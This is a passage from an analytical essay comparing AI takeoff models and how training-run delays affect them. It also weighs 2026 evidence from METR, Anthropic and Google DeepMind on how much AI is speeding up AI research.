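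After that, progress speeds up or slows down depending on r, the number of times software doubles for each doubling of accumulated research. Its median is 1.2 and its range is 0.4 to 3.6. Forethought also caps total software gains at the equivalent of 6 to 16 years of AI progress at recent rates, and reduces r steadily to zero as software approaches the cap. With the median settings, r falls to 1 a sixth of the way to the cap, so progress accelerates until that point and slows down afterward.

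Forethought estimates about a 60% chance of at least three years of AI progress in a single year, and about a 20% chance of at least ten years. A year of progress here means total progress, from software and other sources, at recent rates. Since Forethought assumes that software has supplied half of that progress, software would have to improve about six times as fast as before to produce three years of progress in one year, and 20 times as fast to produce ten.

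The assumed initial speedup explains much of these results. Forethought's distribution gives a 60% chance that it is at least 6 and a 17% chance that it is at least 20. If progress held a constant pace, those would be the chances of three and ten years of progress in one year. They are close to the model's results of 57% and 18%.

The match is partly a coincidence, because progress accelerates in some simulations and slows in others. Acceleration matters much more over shorter periods. Forethought finds a 41% chance of three years of progress in four months or less, which requires software to improve 18 times as fast as before. Without acceleration, the chance would be 21%. This result is the most vulnerable to a delay, because a three-month training run would take up most of the four months.

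When Forethought added retraining to the model, the results hardly changed. The chance of three years of progress in one year went from 56% to 57%, and the chance of three years of progress in four months stayed at 41%. The chance of ten years of progress in one year rose from 17% to 19%. These increases are small enough to be noise from random sampling rather than an effect of retraining. Progress also slows more gradually in the retraining version, because companies can go back to longer training runs once software improves more slowly.

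Retraining matters so little because the method, like Davidson's earlier note, adds just one software doubling to the number needed to double the pace of progress. With the median settings, that number starts at 20, so it becomes 21. The adjustment affects only how quickly progress accelerates. It doesn't change the initial speedup, which Forethought says already allows for training time, and it doesn't make any particular improvement wait for a run to finish. It also lets runs keep getting shorter for as long as progress accelerates.

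This version tests what happens if companies use some of their software gains to speed up training, but not what happens if every new model takes at least a month to train. Davidson's spreadsheet does include a delay, and with a 100-day first run, the explosion took about three times as long.

### When gains have to wait for training

You can tell whether a model contains a fixed delay by doubling the speed of research and checking whether the whole takeoff takes half as long. In Forethought's main model, doubling the initial speedup does halve the length of the entire explosion. The takeoff also takes half as long in the calculation behind *AI 2027*, but not in Lifland's simulator, because experiments there take as long as before. Adding a training run to any of these models would likewise mean that faster research saves less and less time.

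The delay from training runs makes the most difference at the end of a fast takeoff, when the steps are shortest. The three steps in the *AI 2027* forecast take about 3.6, 3.6 and 1.9 months, or about nine months in total. If each step also needed a three-month training run, and research stopped during the run, the total would double to about 18 months. The first step would take about 1.8 times as long, and the last about 2.6 times as long. Ten-day training runs would add only one month in total.

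When AI makes research 5 times as fast, a three-month wait for a training run holds up as much research as people alone would do in 15 months. At a speedup of 250, it holds up about 62 years of such research, and at 2,000, 500 years. Continuing research during training would recover some of this, but that work would have to rely on the older model.

A slow takeoff is much less sensitive to training time. If a takeoff would take five years without delays, three three-month training runs that each stopped research completely would extend it to five years and nine months. So adding training time to a takeoff model should mostly reduce the chance of very fast takeoffs.

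The AI Futures Project's earlier takeoff model assumed that experiment compute would be the main limit, and in December 2025 Kokotajlo said he wanted to think more about "serial speed bottlenecks" for that reason. The *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) introduced a version that simulates the training run of the leading AI model, so that software improvements take effect only through training. This made the predicted takeoff somewhat slower and very fast takeoffs less likely. The project also made the change to estimate what would happen if governments reduced the compute available for AI development.

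The update is the best evidence from these models that the delay matters, because it changes one part of a detailed model and leaves most of the rest unchanged. It also shows how easily forecasters can overlook a slow step. The update mentions the missing training time as an example of the kind of problem that similar models might still contain. To allow for other such problems, one of the three forecasters gave a 25% chance that some unknown bottleneck would prevent AI from going from fully automated coding to matching top experts in under six months.

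Once a takeoff model includes training runs, its developers also have to decide when companies would start them. The AI Futures Model originally gave training a fixed share of compute at all times. A reader suggested letting the company choose the best division instead, but one of the developers pointed out that "best" was hard to define. If the company wanted the strongest possible AI by the end of the year, it should spend all its compute on experiments at first and then switch entirely to training. But real companies don't have one final deadline, and the algorithms that matter are probably those available when the run starts.

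In the deadline version, as in the earlier formula for the longest worthwhile training run, the company should start training later when software improves faster. Models that fix training's share of compute leave out this response, which would shorten the delay from training as research speeds up.

Adding a delay to a takeoff model mainly changes how soon acceleration becomes visible and how much progress fits into a few months, so anyone who forecasts a takeoff lasting weeks has to explain how the company trains its models in that time, or why it doesn't need to. The delay doesn't settle whether progress accelerates, so the AI Futures Project's uncertainty about research taste remains just as important.

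The table compares the six models on the five questions.

| Model | Does a training run take time? | Does experiment runtime stay fixed? | Is compute a separate input? | Is there a penalty for parallel work? | Is there a finite cap? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full Takeoff Model (2023) | No separate delay | No individual experiments | Yes | Usual in growth models of this kind | On software efficiency, at a trillion times today's |
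| Lifland's simulator (2024) | No | Yes, apart from gains from monitoring | It raises effective compute but doesn't limit experiments | Each team can run at most three experiments | Yes, on experiments finished per week |
| GATE (2025) | No separate delay | No individual experiments | Yes, divided between training and running AI | Usual in growth models of this kind | On software efficiency, at 10,000 times today's |
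| *AI 2027* takeoff forecast (April 2025) | No, because the company keeps training existing models | Only informally, in the first speedup | Held constant, with its effect estimated from surveys | Yes, 30 times as many researchers triple the pace | None up to a speedup of 2,000 |
| Forethought's model (August 2025) | Only in one version, where runs shorten as progress accelerates | No individual experiments | Yes, held constant | Yes | On total software progress, but not on the speedup from more labour |
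| AI Futures Model (December 2025, updated 2026) | Not at first, but yes since the 2026 update | No individual experiments | Yes | Yes | About 15 from unlimited coding, but better taste can exceed it |

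## What the speedups observed so far show

In Anthropic's figures for the first half of 2026, AI sped up single research steps, such as writing code, by 4 to 52 times. Published estimates for AI progress as a whole range from no significant speedup at Google DeepMind to roughly a doubling at Anthropic. Amdahl's law would produce such a gap between single-step and overall speedups, but so would rules that put no cap on the overall speedup.

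### Single steps

Anthropic gives two baselines for the eightfold rise in code per engineer, 2024 and 2021 to 2025, but the choice makes little difference because code output per engineer stayed flat until 2025. The bigger problem is that an engineer can merge more lines of code without getting more done.

Mythos Preview achieved the 52-fold speedup on Anthropic's test with code that trains a small AI model. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make that code four times as fast. This is the only one of Anthropic's three figures that concerns the length of a training run, so it would matter a great deal if it carried over to large models. Anthropic warns against assuming that it does, because the result depends on how much the starting code can be improved. A company's code for its largest runs is presumably much more efficient to begin with.

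The fourfold figure is the median self-estimate from Anthropic's March 2026 staff poll. People are bad at judging how much AI speeds them up. In an early 2025 METR trial, software developers thought AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them about 20% slower, though those developers had less experience with AI than Anthropic's staff do. A gain in speed can also differ from the gain in value. In a later survey by METR (2026), the median participant reported working three times as fast with AI, but by the median estimates, AI had made their work only 1.4 to 2 times as valuable.

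METR's 2026 review had already criticised a different survey, the one in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, for its small sample, coarse questions and framing. In Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Ryan Greenblatt guessed, with low confidence, that researcher uplift was about 1.55x. He thought a true fourfold uplift would make AI progress about 1.75 times as fast.

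### From lines of code to researcher uplift

Researchers also think, plan experiments and talk to one another, so eight times the code doesn't mean eight times the research. Kwa (2026) tries to work out what it does mean. Suppose researchers spent a share β of their time coding before AI, and AI helps with nothing else. If code output rises by a factor of M, the simplest standard model gives a researcher uplift of

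U = M^β

With a β of one half and an M of 8, the uplift is the square root of 8, or 2.83. This β is a rough assumption. The uplift would be 1.9 if coding had taken 30% of researchers' time, and 4.3 if it had taken 70%.

That simple model has an elasticity of substitution, σ, of 1. Here σ measures how easily extra code makes up for a lack of other research work, not how easily labour makes up for a lack of compute. Kwa's more general formula is

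U = (β · g^(σ−1) + 1 − β)^(1/(σ−1))

where g is how many times faster AI makes an hour of coding. Anthropic hasn't published g, but for each σ only one value fits an eightfold rise in code, because researchers spend more or less of their time on coding as it gets faster. In the table, β is one half. The last column, calculated from the same formula, gives the uplift if coding took no time at all.

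| σ | Coding speedup that fits 8 times the code | Share of time now spent coding | Researcher uplift now | Uplift with instant coding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | None | None | 2 |
| 0.3 | 114 | 3.5% | 2.56 | 2.7 |
| 0.5 | 23 | 17% | 2.75 | 4 |
| 0.7 | 12.5 | 32% | 2.80 | 10 |
| 1 | 8 | 50% | 2.83 | No cap |
| 2 | 4.8 | 83% | 2.91 | No cap |

When σ is 0, each piece of research needs a fixed amount of work other than coding, and Kwa's formula becomes Amdahl's law. (Amdahl's law corresponded to a σ of 0.5 in the earlier formula for labour and compute because a company can't turn spare labour into chips, whereas researchers can spend the time they save on coding on other work.) An eightfold rise in code rules out a σ of 0 unless coding originally took at least 87.5% of researchers' time. A σ of 0.3 is possible but hard to believe, since researchers would have to code 114 times as fast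 and spend almost none of their time coding. Kwa concludes that σ is probably at least 0.5.

With a σ of 0.5, uplift would be 2.75 today and would still be capped at 4, however fast coding became. Kwa's inference also covers only the work that researchers do in the fast loops. Engineers can merge code while a large model trains, so the amount they merge is weak evidence of how much the training run slows overall progress.

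The inference is weaker if AI writes wordier code than people do. In METR's early 2025 trial, ten developers wrote between 1.22 and 2.57 times as many lines when they could use AI. At the middle of that range, 1.83, Anthropic's eightfold rise would be equivalent to only a 4.4-fold rise. Kwa applies this correction to a version of the model in which AI speeds up routine code more than important code, and gets an uplift of 1.84 to 2.08, compared with 2.33 to 2.66 without the correction.

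Kwa doubts that wordiness explains most of the rise. AI already wrote most of Anthropic's code in the last quarter of 2025, when code per person was 2.5 times its old level. That figure rose to 5.8 times and then 8 times over the next two quarters, though the newer models don't seem much wordier than the older ones.

Some of the extra code may be barely useful. For example, Kwa's colleagues at METR have used AI to build a tool that draws the dependencies between a project's tasks, and to redo a project's statistical method for a single check. If AI code is 1.5 times as wordy, and half of what remains after correcting for that is worthless, the eightfold rise becomes 2.7-fold and the uplift in the simplest model falls to 1.6. A strict bottleneck would then be possible again if coding had originally taken at least 63% of researchers' time. Researchers may also write more code than is useful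 because coding has become more fun. Kwa's central estimate for the uplift from coding agents is still about 2.5, but others at METR disagree.

Kwa converts researcher uplift into an overall research speedup by raising it to the power of 0.55, a rule suggested by Greenblatt. Under this rule, an uplift of 2.83 would make research 1.77 times as fast, and doubling the speed of research would require an uplift of 3.5. Cotra thinks doubling the pace of capability progress now requires much more, roughly a tenfold uplift. Cotra's estimate also accounts for growth in training compute that researchers don't affect, and for ideas getting harder to find.

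### The pace of progress at Anthropic

METR's November 2026 assessment measured how fast Anthropic's models were improving. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at the company for 11 weeks. They interviewed about 15 employees and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staff numbers and AI use.

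METR's main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark results into one score. Since October 2025, Anthropic's scores have risen 1.9 times as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025. The 95% confidence interval is 1.5 to 2.8, and other ways of analysing the data give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. METR's overall estimate of a doubling applies to well-specified tasks and also draws on evidence that Anthropic redacted. METR wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3.

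Including newer, unreleased internal models raises the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9. Mowshowitz explains that from the public models alone, someone could argue that capability jumped once, with Mythos Preview, and otherwise rose at its old rate. The internal models make that much harder to argue.

When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make its later progress look faster than it was. Or Anthropic may tune its models less closely to benchmarks than other companies do.

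METR guesses that AI is responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration. If progress is 1.9 times as fast and AI caused 80% of the increase, AI alone would have made it about 1.7 times as fast. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that METR thinks other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. METR also found that AI can't yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training by itself, so whatever it adds to the pace still depends heavily on people.

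Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, key intermediate measures, METR's estimates of algorithmic progress and details of its forecasts, so outsiders can't check these conclusions.

Anthropic's public statements have been more cautious than METR's. In April 2026, the company said that AI's effect on its overall progress was "well short" of a sustained doubling. In August, it said AI was making research significantly faster, but not yet by a factor of 2. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that, in the private version of the August document, Anthropic put its central estimate just below 2 and said the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one indicator in that version. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) considers it plausible that Anthropic's mid-July models had already crossed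 the company's early-warning threshold.

### Google DeepMind's different result

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), the October safety report for its newest model, reported no significant speedup in Google DeepMind's own progress. Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (October 2026) summarises the main findings. AI wrote most of the company's production code, but people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. The company's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate. Argon scored above that trend, which Google DeepMind attributed to more compute and organisational investment.

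In late November, the head of Google DeepMind, Koray Kavukcuoglu, was more positive about AI's contribution, calling recursive self-improvement a major factor behind the lab's growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). The article uses the term for AI that helps scientists design, train, debug and improve its successors, which is much weaker than AI that improves itself without people.

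The two statements may both be true. AI can do much of the work on a new model without speeding up progress if that work is also getting harder. Frequent launches, such as the four Gemini 4 models Google had launched by then, don't necessarily mean that capability is rising faster. A company can release several versions of one base model, as OpenAI did before GPT-5.5. Kavukcuoglu may also have been describing changes that came too late for the October report. He gave no measurement that would settle the question.

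### Working Amdahl's law backwards

Earlier calculations started with a serial share and found the speedup. The same formula can be run the other way, from an observed speedup to the share of the work that AI must have sped up:

f = (1 − 1/S) / (1 − 1/s)

Here s is the speedup of the researchers' own work and S is the speedup of progress as a whole. Anthropic's staff informally report an uplift of 12, and METR's estimate of overall progress is about 2. With those values, the formula gives an f of 55% and a cap of 2.2. If Amdahl's law applied and these figures were right, Anthropic would already have almost all the speedup that faster researchers could bring.

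But a power law, which has no cap, fits the same two figures. If the overall speedup is the uplift raised to a fixed exponent, the exponent is 0.28, because 12^0.28 is about 2. Doubling the uplift to 24 would give an overall speedup of 2.1 under Amdahl's law and 2.4 under the power law. At an uplift of 1,000, the predictions are 2.2 and 6.9.

Both predictions for an uplift of 24 fall well within METR's interval of 1.5 to 2.8. If future measurements had intervals proportionally as wide, the two rules could be told apart only once the uplift reached about 40, when Anthropic's researchers would be doing more than a month's work every day.

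Small changes in the starting figures also change the cap a lot:

| Researcher uplift | Overall speedup | Share of work sped up | Cap under Amdahl's law | Power law's prediction at an uplift of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 1.3 | 25% | 1.34 | 2.1 |
| 12 | 2 | 55% | 2.2 | 6.9 |
| 12 | 3 | 73% | 3.7 | 21 |
| 4 | 2 | 67% | 3 | 32 |

The uplift of 4 in the last row comes from Anthropic's March poll, seven months before METR finished its work, so that row is only a test of how much the uplift matters. The other pairs are flawed too, because staff compare their output with what it would be without AI, while METR compares Anthropic's recent progress with a period when AI already helped somewhat. METR also thinks AI caused most, but not all, of the speedup.

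We couldn't infer how long training runs take from the cap of 2.2, even if it were right. In the 15-month example, where the three-month training run is the only slow step, researchers working 12 times as fast would make progress 3.75 times as fast. A speedup of only 2 means that another step is also slow, that the training run takes a larger share of the time, or that uplift is below 12.

A longer training run would fit the numbers, since the remaining 45% of a 14-month generation is 6.4 months, between the two extrapolated run lengths of 5.3 and 7.5 months. But this match is weak evidence, because it depends on researchers doing nothing useful while a model trains. Under Cotra's square-root rule, with chips supplying half of capability growth, an uplift of 12 makes progress 2.2 times as fast even with no waiting for training runs. The same rule gives speedups of 2.9 times at an uplift of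 24 and 16 times at an uplift of 1,000, before accounting for ideas getting harder to find.

### Other reasons for faster progress

More computing power could also speed up AI progress, but it can explain an acceleration only if compute is growing faster than before. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute isn't the reason for the acceleration at Anthropic. Compute for experiments is a separate input. Kwa calculates that if compute grew eightfold over two years while researcher uplift reached 3.5, research would go 5.1 times as fast, but AI would account for only a factor of 2 in that speedup.

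Companies can also shift existing compute to reinforcement learning. *METR Time Horizons* looks at the length of software tasks that models can complete, which was growing about tenfold a year, up from about threefold before 2024. The post forecasts that growth will slow again in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a sizable part of companies' compute spending. A company that spends 1% of its training compute on reinforcement learning can increase that amount fiftyfold by moving to an even split with pretraining, but after that it can at most double it without more chips. Such a shift could speed up progress for a year or two even if AI did none of the research.

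Popst, a commenter on the AI Alignment Forum, makes a similar argument based on timing. Epoch AI found that frontier models began to improve nearly twice as fast in 2024, and Popst thinks this was at least 18 months before AI coding tools gave researchers much help. That is a good reason not to credit AI with every acceleration. It affects METR's estimate less, because METR measured acceleration beyond a baseline that starts in March 2024 and so probably already includes much of the earlier speedup.

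Epoch AI has compared several possible trends for its capability index, including curves that keep getting steeper and a pair of straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for other models. If the pair of lines is right, progress changed pace when reasoning models arrived and has been steady since. A feedback loop between AI and AI research should instead make progress keep accelerating, unless something holds it back.

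Figures for the whole industry can suggest an acceleration that no single company has experienced. According to Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, the combined revenue of frontier AI companies other than Google grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of 8-fold in early 2026. But OpenAI's revenue had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's tenfold. Combined growth sped up largely because Anthropic became a bigger part of the total. METR's main estimate avoids this problem by following one company.

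But METR's estimate covers only about a year of faster progress, less than the nearly 14 months between OpenAI's last two new base models. Anthropic may train base models more often, but only a few long runs fit in a year if they happen one after another. Better post-training and scaffolding could double the pace for a year and then run out of easy gains. If progress keeps speeding up through several more base models, a temporary burst will be a much less likely explanation.
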